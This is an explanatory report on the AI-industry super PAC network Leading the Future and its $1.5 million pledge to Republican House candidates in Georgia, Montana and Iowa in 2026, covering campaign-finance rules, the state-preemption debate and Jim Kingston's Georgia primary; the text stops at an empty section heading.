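# Leading the Future's $1.5 million pledge in the 2026 Georgia, Montana and Iowa Republican House primaries

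## The pledge and the group that made it

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or plan its spending with them. Executives and investors in artificial intelligence (AI) launched it in August 2025, and it works mainly through affiliated committees. In April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates pledged to spend $1.5 million on three Republicans running for the US House of Representatives: Jim Kingston in Georgia's 1st District, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st and Chris McGowan in Iowa's 4th. All three won their party's nomination. In the general election on 3 November, Kingston won narrowly, McGowan also won, and Flint lost to a Democrat.

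The pledge became public on 6 April, when Fox News published *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026). The article gave only the total, with no breakdown by race. An equal split would have been $500,000 per candidate, but Leading the Future could as easily have intended most of the money for one state. The plan covered broadcast, cable and digital ads, as well as direct mail.

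Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two leaders, told Fox News that "our recent success across other primaries" had let the group expand, and that it would keep supporting candidates who saw a need for national AI rules. That success was in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, where candidates the network supported had won or reached a runoff in March, and the network itself claimed that its money had helped them win.

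Pack and Steinhauser wrote that the three districts were "reliably Republican" and that all three candidates faced primary challengers in contests where outside money could prove decisive. But McGowan was the only candidate on the Republican primary ballot in Iowa's 4th, and Flint's defeat in November showed that a Democrat could win Montana's 1st. These errors matter because the usual case for such spending depends on both a safe district and a real primary contest.

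### Primaries, safe seats and open seats

Each of the 435 House districts elects one member every two years, and in most of them a Republican faces a Democrat in November. Ordinary voters choose each party's candidate some months earlier, in a primary election that the state runs. In many other countries, party officials or dues-paying members choose the candidates.

A safe seat is a district that one party can expect to win whoever its nominee is, so that party's primary in practice decides who goes to Congress. Far fewer people vote in the primary than in November. They also cannot choose by party, as most general election voters do, because all the candidates belong to the same one. Their familiarity with the candidates therefore matters more, and advertising can increase it.

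Outside groups have another reason to spend when a seat is open, meaning its current holder is not running again. Incumbents rarely lose primaries. When a seat is open, several little-known candidates may compete, and a few hundred thousand dollars can buy a large share of the ads. The winner of a safe seat may hold it for many terms, so a group with business before Congress can benefit from its early help for years.

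Spending by AI super PACs in 2026, including those that want stricter regulation, broadly fits this reasoning. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compared independent ratings of each race with campaign-finance records from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and found that, days before the general election, only 5 percent of these groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public hostility to AI may also be part of the explanation, since campaign-finance observers told Sledge that it had driven the industry away from close contests.

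The reasoning also has limits that matter for the April pledge. If the seat is not safe, a candidate can win the primary but lose in November, and the sponsor gets nothing. If the candidate has no primary opponent, ads cannot change the result.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

Super PACs date from 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections, and a later appeals court decision, *SpeechNow v. FEC*, helped give rise to committees that pool such money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The appeals court struck down limits on contributions to groups that only make independent expenditures, so individuals, companies, unions and other political committees can give a super PAC as much as they like. Foreign nationals, federal contractors,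 national banks and federally chartered corporations may not contribute, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it may not give any of this money to a candidate. An ordinary political action committee may contribute to candidates, but the FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 2* (2026), a set of training materials, puts the limit for an established committee at $5,000 per candidate per election. An equal third of the Leading the Future pledge would be $500,000, a hundred times that limit. The super PAC may legally spend that much because it buys its own advertising, which it must do independently of the candidates.

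The law calls that advertising an independent expenditure. According to the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, the message must expressly urge the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, and the spender must not have made it in consultation with, or at the request of, any candidate or party. Phrases such as "Smith for Congress" meet the first requirement. A message can also meet it without such words if a reasonable person could only read it as a call to elect or defeat someone.

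The FEC judges whether a spender and a campaign have coordinated an ad by looking at who paid for it, what it contains and how the two sides dealt with each other. Dealings that count include a request from the candidate, the candidate's involvement in the ad's content or timing, and substantial discussion of the campaign's plans. Sharing a contractor can also count if the contractor worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and uses or passes on inside information about it. But a super PAC may base its themes on a candidate's public website, speeches and interviews, so an independent ad can closely resemble the candidate's own message without breaking the rule.

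A public pledge falls outside these categories. It is not a contribution, since Kingston, Flint and McGowan received nothing and the network could not lawfully have paid them. Pack and Steinhauser wrote of an outside group's "contributions" in the everyday sense of the word. A pledge is not yet an independent expenditure either, because the FEC treats an expenditure as made on the day the ad reaches the public. An announcement to a news outlet triggers no FEC report and creates no debt. After 6 April the network could still spend more or less than $1.5 million, or move money between states.

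Under FEC rules, once a committee's independent expenditures, such as ads, reach $10,000 in a race, it must file a report within 48 hours, and again for each further $10,000. From the 19th day before the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. For these primaries, the stricter rules took effect on 30 April in Georgia and on 14 May in Montana and Iowa. Each report identifies the candidate, the amount, the purpose and the firm that received the money, so the filings show how spending was divided among the three races, which the pledge did not specify.

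### The network behind the pledge

The network went public on 25 August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its launch announcement, which appears in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), set out a plan for federal and state super PACs and nonprofit advocacy groups. These groups would support candidates who shared the industry's agenda and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections. They would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand across the country during 2026. The agenda centred on federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws.

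Moffatt and the network's other leader, Josh Vlasto, come from opposite parties. Vlasto was press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Moffatt was a digital director for Republican Mitt Romney's campaign (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*) and founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory. The firm's clients include more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress, according to Georgia CEO, which makes the rule on common contractors a practical concern. A firm can meet that rule with a written firewall that stops information from passing between staff who serve a campaign and staff who serve the super PAC.

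Four people supplied nearly all of the $50.3 million that Leading the Future itself raised in 2025. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site that examined the year-end filings, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also gave $12.5 million each. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money, lists another $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz on 11 February 2026. The filing that disclosed these later donations came out on 15 April, nine days after the pledge.

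Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave far less. One of his companies gave $250,000 directly to American Mission, the network's super PAC for Republican races, which later reported the spending on Kingston, Flint and McGowan. Think Big is its counterpart for Democratic races. Leading the Future raises most of the network's money and passes much of it to these two affiliates. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million by the beginning of November 2026, including $20 million to each affiliate.

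American Mission had already received enough money to cover the pledge. Leading the Future sent it $5 million in 2025 and, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. With Lonsdale's $250,000 gift, the total was $10.25 million, and the $1.5 million pledge is about 15 percent of that.

The division by party lets the same donors appeal to Democratic and Republican voters with messages that would clash if they appeared under one name. Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat, compared two of the network's ads, neither of which mentioned AI. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", the movement around President Donald Trump, while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

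The structure also affects what a voter can learn from an ad. The law requires the sponsor of an independent expenditure to name itself and state that no candidate authorized the message. A viewer in Georgia would have seen the name American Mission, which does not identify the industry behind it. Anyone who looked up the FEC filings could have traced the money to Leading the Future and then to the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz. Citation Needed argues that the layers obscure the source of the funds, which for the super PACs is true of the ads but much less true of the public record.

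Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported its creation in October 2025 and described its task as issue advertising, meaning ads that promote the industry's legislative aims in Congress and the states. Nathan Leamer, a former Targeted Victory executive, runs it. Such a group can name a candidate in an ad and comment on that person's record on AI. NOTUS reported that as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" and "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total. The FEC also applies a "reasonable person" test, so avoiding those phrases may not always be enough. Even so, a nonprofit can spend money around an election that never appears among the independent expenditures, so FEC totals for the network are a minimum.

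In August 2026, after the spring primaries, the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centers, the large computing sites where AI runs.

### The model: Fairshake

The network took its design from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC that started in late 2023, got most of its money from Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies the firm had invested in, Coinbase and Ripple. Fairshake and its affiliates, the Republican Defend American Jobs and the Democratic Protect Progress, spent about $135 million in the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Vlasto was Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, so the two networks have shared a leader as well as a major funder.

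Fairshake built a very large fund and made sure politicians knew about it. Candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules could expect heavy spending against them, while allies and potential allies in either party could expect help. One person told Transformer, "If you are anti we will tear you apart." In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and its network took part in the defeat of Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto. It is hard to establish how far the money caused either loss, but the method works as long as other politicians believe that it did.

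The ads were seldom about the industry's own business. The Washington Times (2024) observed that none of the ads supporting Bernie Moreno, Brown's Republican opponent, mentioned cryptocurrency. One from Defend American Jobs promoted Moreno's support for Trump's economic program and for action on the border, subjects that motivate Republican voters. American Mission's ad for Gober, which praises him as a "MAGA warrior", takes the same approach.

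Leading the Future copied the threatening side of the method in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, called that primary the biggest fight between the AI groups. The pledge to Kingston, Flint and McGowan follows the friendlier side, in which a group spends modest sums on likely winners and hopes they will be sympathetic to its views later. This approach may also explain why the network would announce the money before spending it. The announcement itself benefits a group that relies on its reputation, because other candidates learn that help is available if they share its views on AI.

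Trump had endorsed the network's candidates in Montana and Iowa before it backed them, so any estimate of what its money achieved there has to account for his endorsements. He had not yet endorsed a candidate in Georgia when the pledge became public.

| District and candidate | Departing member | Primary date (2026) | Trump's endorsement as of 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia's 1st: Jim Kingston | Buddy Carter, running for the US Senate | 19 May | None yet |
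| Montana's 1st: Aaron Flint | Ryan Zinke, retiring | 2 June | Flint |
| Iowa's 4th: Chris McGowan | Randy Feenstra, running for governor | 2 June | McGowan |

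## What the group wanted from Congress, and who opposed it

Moffatt told Fox News that the network's candidates understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI", which could mean new federal rules, an end to state ones, or both. NOTUS called the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their AI laws. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, told The Hill that the group wanted a "pro-growth, pro-innovation AI policy" and thought a national framework was the best way to get one, according to a copy of the article on the blog Spiegelstuff (2026). In these statements, neither Moffatt nor Hunt named a duty that Congress should place on AI companies. The Trump administration had published a more detailed plan on 20 March, 17 days before the pledge, and had made much the same case for a single federal rule as the network did.

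### What preemption would remove

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can bar states from regulating a subject at all. A bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would set a minimum for child safety and still let states give minors more protection, according to the law firm Steptoe. The administration wants Congress to bar states from regulating much of AI.

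The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It did not define the term but gave three examples. States could not regulate the development of AI, burden people's use of AI for things that are legal without it, or penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and the protection of children, their zoning power over data centers, and control of how their own agencies use AI.

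The number of state laws this would displace would depend on how a bill is worded. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, wrote that a broad ban on state regulation of "AI development" could make Colorado's AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions unenforceable.

The plan offers much less to replace them. It includes some protections for minors, but it opposes any new federal body to regulate AI and relies on existing agencies and industry-led standards. For the most advanced models, known as frontier models, it proposes only that national security agencies understand what the models can do and plan for the dangers. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's CSET, noted that frontier risks were not a major focus of the plan.

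### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, covers frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Large developers of frontier models have the heaviest duties. According to AI Law Wiki, the original version defined frontier models partly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the amended version counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing their models' risks and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They must also file disclosures with the state and report a safety incident within 72 hours of identifying it.

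A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will evaluate the developers. The state attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. None of these duties requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model.

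The network's first ad against Bores claimed that the act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The March amendments came after the ad and weakened that objection by bringing the act close to a California law already in force. A large developer still has to comply with two similar but not identical laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists New York's additions on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. The White House plan would probably override both laws, because they regulate how companies develop AI.

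### The attempts to pass a federal rule

Supporters of preemption first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill in May 2025, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Alliance for the Future, a group that favours preemption, called this "a serious loss for American innovation" in *After Reconciliation*. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language by November. That attempt also failed, and NOTUS attributed both defeats to opposition from members of both parties.

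Trump then acted without Congress. He signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on indirect pressure:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
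- The commerce secretary was to identify "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress, and the plan of March 2026 followed.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards preemption since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

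Congress had passed no preemption law when the network made its pledge in April. Later proposals offered more federal regulation in exchange for limits on the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate its use. It would also turn much of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress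 should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, which had criticized the June draft, welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a comment published by Capitol Releases. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*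 (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

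### The arguments on each side

The main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. In his order, Trump warned of 50 regulatory regimes, which he said start-ups would find especially hard to manage. A coalition of advocacy groups extended this argument in a letter to Congress, which the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (2026) published in January. The coalition wrote that state laws reduce competition because small firms cannot absorb the cost, while large firms may be able to.

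This argument is weak against the RAISE Act, since most start-ups earn far less than the act's threshold of $500 million a year. It is stronger against laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which can affect much smaller companies.

Opponents also dispute that a patchwork of state laws exists. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. If so, companies face less confusion than the industry fears. But this argument also supports another complaint in Trump's order, that some states regulate beyond their borders, because people in Georgia, Montana and Iowa do not elect legislators in New York or California.

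The other main argument is about China. In its launch announcement, published by Georgia CEO, the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and Trump's order described a race with adversaries. Neither document estimates how much state laws slow American companies. The AI company Anthropic, which funds the other side, also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but it sees no conflict between that goal and safety rules, and it favours tighter export controls on advanced chips.

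Opponents' strongest objection is that federal protections do not yet exist. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation to the pro-regulation side in February, it wrote that there was "no federal framework on the horizon". Overriding state laws then would have removed the only laws written specifically for frontier models. States can also test different approaches before Congress settles on one, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they were doing so.

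R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* responds that preemption could be temporary and that existing laws and federal agencies would still apply. Those general laws would still protect against fraud, for example, but they do not require a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident within 72 hours. Even temporary preemption could therefore leave developers without those requirements.

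Both sides say they want a federal framework. They disagree about how strict it should be and whether Congress may override state laws before it has put strong rules in their place.

### The groups on the other side

Public First Action is the network's main opponent. Two former House members, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded the nonprofit in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Like the network, it works through a separate super PAC for each party, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats. A third, Public First PAC, is bipartisan. Public First Action wants frontier developers to be more open about risks, and it opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. It also supports chip export controls and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological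 weapons and cyberattacks.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not have to disclose its donors, and Citation Needed calls it a "dark money group", a common label for such political nonprofits. Anthropic, however, disclosed that it gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In July, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could be used to influence an election, but money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. In February, Anthropic wrote that the policies it supported were not for its own benefit and would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

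The super PACs' filings show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. At the end of June, the three super PACs had about $2.1 million in cash between them, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC with support from tech workers, had almost $400,000. Democratic organizers founded it to campaign for strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against the political influence of AI billionaires.

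Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported $18.5 million in independent expenditures by 1 December, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Of that, $15 million supported Bores, who lost his primary. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists another $7.9 million from the Republican affiliate. Neither super PAC spent anything on the races in Georgia's 1st, Montana's 1st or Iowa's 4th, so American Mission did not compete with them there.

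### Why a House seat matters

Preemption needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A single House vote can occasionally be decisive. The budget bill containing the 2025 moratorium passed the House 215 to 214, although members were voting on taxes and spending as well as AI. A few extra Republicans in the new Congress cannot pass a bill on their own, but they could matter to a compromise like the FRONTIER Act if it divides both parties.

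Members also influence legislation in committee, which most bills never leave. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the 2025 moratorium, and its members can amend a bill before it reaches the full House. New members rarely get a seat on that committee, so a group that helps elect one may wait years for the full benefit. Hunt told Axios that the network's aim was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", which suggests it was prepared to wait.

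Campaign spending can also influence members who are already in Congress. The network promised scorecards of legislators in its launch announcement, and its campaign against Bores showed that the author of an AI safety law might become a target. Public First Action has tried to reassure politicians who support such laws. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", and the group started a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed them. Its first ads featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

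## Georgia's 1st District: Jim Kingston

Georgia's 1st District covers the southeast corner of the state and has about 800,000 people. It includes the port cities of Savannah and Brunswick, several military bases and a wide stretch of rural counties. The seat opened on 8 May 2025, when its Republican member, Buddy Carter, announced that he would run for the US Senate. Carter had won 62 percent of the vote in 2024. He finished third in the Senate primary with 25.1 percent, according to Coastal Courier's *Liberty voters back primary winners, leaders* (2026). Republicans chose their candidate for his House seat the same day.

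### Six Republicans

Jim Kingston entered the race in June 2025 and announced he had raised $500,000 in a week. He sold commercial insurance and had never run for office, but voters knew his surname because his father, Jack Kingston, had represented the district for 22 years. Jack Kingston lost a Senate primary in 2014 and then became a lobbyist in Washington.

The Current (2026), a news site that covers coastal Georgia, examined Kingston's background a week before the primary. He attended the University of Georgia but did not graduate, and he managed about 30 clients for a division of Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker. On 16 May 2025, eight days after Carter's announcement, he updated his voter registration, listing a house near Savannah that his mother owned as his residence and a flat in Atlanta as his mailing address. His campaign manager said he had moved back full-time during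 the pandemic, but three people told The Current that he became a regular presence only around the time his campaign began.

Kingston's rivals called him "the Atlanta candidate" and complained that he rarely came to county Republican Party forums. At one in February, a card with his name hung in front of an empty chair. He relied instead on paid advertising and invitation-only events, which he could afford. At the end of 2025 he had $1.38 million in cash, more than twice as much as the other five candidates combined, according to The Current.

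Pat Farrell, who owned several small businesses, was the only one of the six who had held elected office. He had served for more than 20 years as a commissioner in Chatham County, which includes Savannah. Kandiss Taylor, an educator from rural Appling County, had run for governor in 2022 and chaired the Republican Party in the district. Brian Montgomery was a retired Army officer, Krista Penn was a nurse who had served in the Navy, and Eugene Yu was a retired businessman who had lost four races for Congress.

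All five promised to support President Trump's agenda, as Kingston did, so the candidates argued mostly about each other's experience and local roots. The Current reported on 26 April that no independent pollster had surveyed the race and that Kingston was the presumed front-runner because of his donations and endorsements.

### The pledge, Trump's endorsement and the start of voting

The network announced its pledge on 6 April, six weeks before the primary. That week Jim Jordan, the Ohio congressman who chairs the House Judiciary Committee and is a prominent Trump ally, spoke for Kingston at a rally near Savannah. At least 175 people came, according to The Current, which called it "far from certain" that the traditional Republican families backing Kingston were numerous enough to win him the nomination. Some of these families were less enthusiastic about Trump than the typical primary voter.

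Trump endorsed Kingston on 14 April, eight days after the pledge. In a post on Truth Social, his social media platform, he called Kingston a "MAGA warrior" and a successful businessman, and praised Kingston's father at length. House Speaker Mike Johnson endorsed Kingston soon afterwards, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's website (AJC, 2026).

In Georgia, the network chose its candidate before Trump did. It took little risk, since Kingston already had the most money and well-known supporters. Trump may have chosen him for the same reason. The Current suggested that the president wanted to be seen backing front-runners while rising prices and the war with Iran were hurting him politically.

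That day, Trump also endorsed Houston Gaines, a state legislator running for the open seat in Georgia's 10th District. Johnson endorsed Gaines as well, and Jordan had campaigned for him during the same trip to Georgia. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the network spent money on both Kingston and Gaines. Kingston's national supporters backed the same two front-runners within a few weeks of each other, which makes it hard to isolate what any one supporter contributed.

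The six candidates debated on television on 26 April, the first time Kingston had debated his rivals face to face. Early voting ran from 27 April to 15 May, and the primary was on 19 May.

### The advertisements

American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, reported spending $960,428 in support of Kingston and nothing against his opponents, according to Transformer. That was slightly more than Kingston's own campaign had spent by 29 April. The ads therefore presumably focused on promoting Kingston rather than attacking Farrell or Taylor.

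Little is on record about the ads' content, including whether they mentioned AI. The best guide is the network's advertising for other Republicans. According to a CNN report carried by KION, a California television station, American Mission's ad for Chris Gober in Texas called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. On 14 April, Trump called Kingston a "MAGA warrior", a phrase American Mission also used for Gober. From that date, American Mission could have presented Kingston in the same way and cited the president. If it did, Georgia voters learned from the ads that Kingston supported Trump, but not why an AI group wanted him in Congress.

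The cryptocurrency industry also supported Kingston, on a much smaller scale. Defend American Jobs, the Republican affiliate of the crypto super PAC Fairshake, reported spending $54,935 on direct mail for him, about 6 percent of American Mission's total. Follow the Crypto, a website that tracks the industry's political spending, dates the mailing to 4 May, a week into early voting. The entry lists the candidate as "Jack Kingston", apparently confusing him with his father. The site showed no other crypto spending for Kingston by mid-May, but the final total may be higher.

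Gaines again received similar support, with $64,338 of mail on the same day. Neither was a priority for the industry. In April alone, Fairshake's Democratic affiliate spent more than $2 million on media for Jasmine Clark in Georgia's 13th District, a safe Democratic seat.

Kingston's own campaign could also advertise heavily at the end of the race. On 29 April, almost three weeks before the primary, it had $949,215 in cash. His five rivals had about $150,000 between them. Farrell, the best funded of them, had already spent nearly $594,000 and had $62,832 left.

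### AI and data centers in the campaign

Kingston said very little about AI in public. In a Coastal Courier interview around the time of the pledge, *Kingston aims to stand out in crowded field of 1st District candidates*, he promised "scaling back all these regulations and all these taxes" and wanted the area to stay friendly to business. He did not mention AI or data centers. Club for Growth PAC, the political committee of a group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, endorsed him, predicting that he would "slash regulations".

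Those views fit the network's general outlook, but they do not show how Kingston would vote on federal preemption. He campaigned on a dislike of regulation, which might lead him to want Congress to override state AI laws, and on a distrust of Washington, which might lead him to prefer leaving the matter to the states. The clearest public indication of his position was Moffatt's general remark to Pack and Steinhauser that the network's candidates saw the need for a national framework.

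The pledge came up in the debate of 26 April, which is available with a transcript as Atlanta Press Club's *Georgia Congressional District One Republicans* (2026). The moderator and the two journalists on the panel asked about the cost of living, health care, guns and the war with Iran, among other subjects, but not about AI. Each candidate could then question an opponent, and Taylor chose Kingston. She said that counties in the district were fighting data centers and solar farms, and that, according to Fox News, he "took $1.5 million from Silicon Valley to push their agenda". She asked how voters could trust him to protect their interests.

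Taylor had misread the report in two ways. The $1.5 million was for three candidates in three states, and the network had promised to spend it on their behalf, not to give it to them. Kingston could have explained this, but he replied only that he had not "been paid millions of dollars" and that 90 percent of his donations came from Georgia. His answer addressed contributions to his campaign, not the network's own spending. He did not say whether he welcomed the network's help, what he thought of its aims or where he stood on data centers. Taylor responded that Kingston should sue Fox News if its report was false, then returned to the subject of the forums Kingston had missed.

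Announcing the support in advance gave an opponent something to use against Kingston before most people had voted, but the exchange seems to have had little effect. The Current's report on the debate focused on Kingston's ties to Atlanta and did not mention the exchange. The other four candidates did not take up the subject and left little on record about AI or state AI laws.

Data centers became a much larger issue after the primary. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), published on 22 July, the AI company OpenAI announced a project in Effingham County, near Savannah. Georgia Power is to supply it with 3.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, in stages between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI promised that the project would not raise residents' electricity rates.

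Hundreds of people protested outside an OpenAI information event for residents, while dozens inside asked company staff about jobs, according to The Current. Amanda Hollowell, by then the Democratic candidate in the 1st District, joined the protesters. Kingston seems to have made no public statement about the project.

Nothing on record links the money spent on Kingston to the data center, though a voter might suspect a connection because OpenAI's president is one of the network's largest donors. The pledge came more than three months before the announcement and also covered candidates in Montana and Iowa. Effingham County also lies partly in another congressional district, as the Effingham Herald's *Smith, Hollowell Advance in Georgia Congressional Runoffs* (2026) shows.

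### The primary result

Georgia, unlike most states, requires a majority to win a primary. If nobody gets one, the top two candidates meet in a runoff, which in 2026 was on 16 June, four weeks after the primary. With six candidates dividing the vote, Kingston could have finished far ahead and still had to face Farrell in the runoff. The Current wrote that observers expected him to come first and that the only question was whether he would avoid a runoff.

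He did, with 52.4 percent:

| Candidate | Raised by 29 April | Primary votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Kingston | $1,862,606 | 37,025 | 52.4% |
| Pat Farrell | $656,764 | 12,193 | 17.2% |
| Kandiss Taylor | $92,438 | 8,875 | 12.6% |
| Brian Montgomery | $267,832 | 7,088 | 10.0% |
| Eugene Yu | $143,070 | 3,083 | 4.4% |
| Krista Penn | $21,417 | 2,428 | 3.4% |

Williams and Rocha (2026) wrote in *Georgia voters pick likely future congresswoman, send other hopefuls to runoffs* that Kingston "narrowly" won the nomination. He received three times as many votes as Farrell, so the win was narrow only relative to the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Kingston received 1,679 votes more than half of the 70,692 cast. If that many of his supporters had chosen someone else, there would have been a runoff. The margin is small enough that outside money could have affected the outcome.

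Kingston might still have won a runoff, but runoffs can reverse a first-round result, as the Democratic contest in the same district showed. Joyce Griggs, a retired lawyer and Army veteran who had run several times before, led Hollowell by 34.5 percent to 24.7 percent on 19 May. Turnout then fell from 57,159 to 23,824 in the runoff, which Hollowell won with 53 percent. Kingston would have entered a runoff in a much stronger position than Griggs, because his lead over Farrell was more than three times as large as hers over Hollowell.

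Fundraising does not fully explain the results. Taylor raised about a seventh as much as Farrell but won almost three-quarters as many votes. She also beat Montgomery, who raised nearly three times as much as she did. Her campaign for governor had already made her known to Republican voters.

Local reporters attributed Kingston's strength to his money, Trump's endorsement and his family name, both in The Current's report on primary night and in AJC's voter guide, *U.S. House District 1* (2026). Neither piece mentioned the AI network's spending.

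### A narrow win in November

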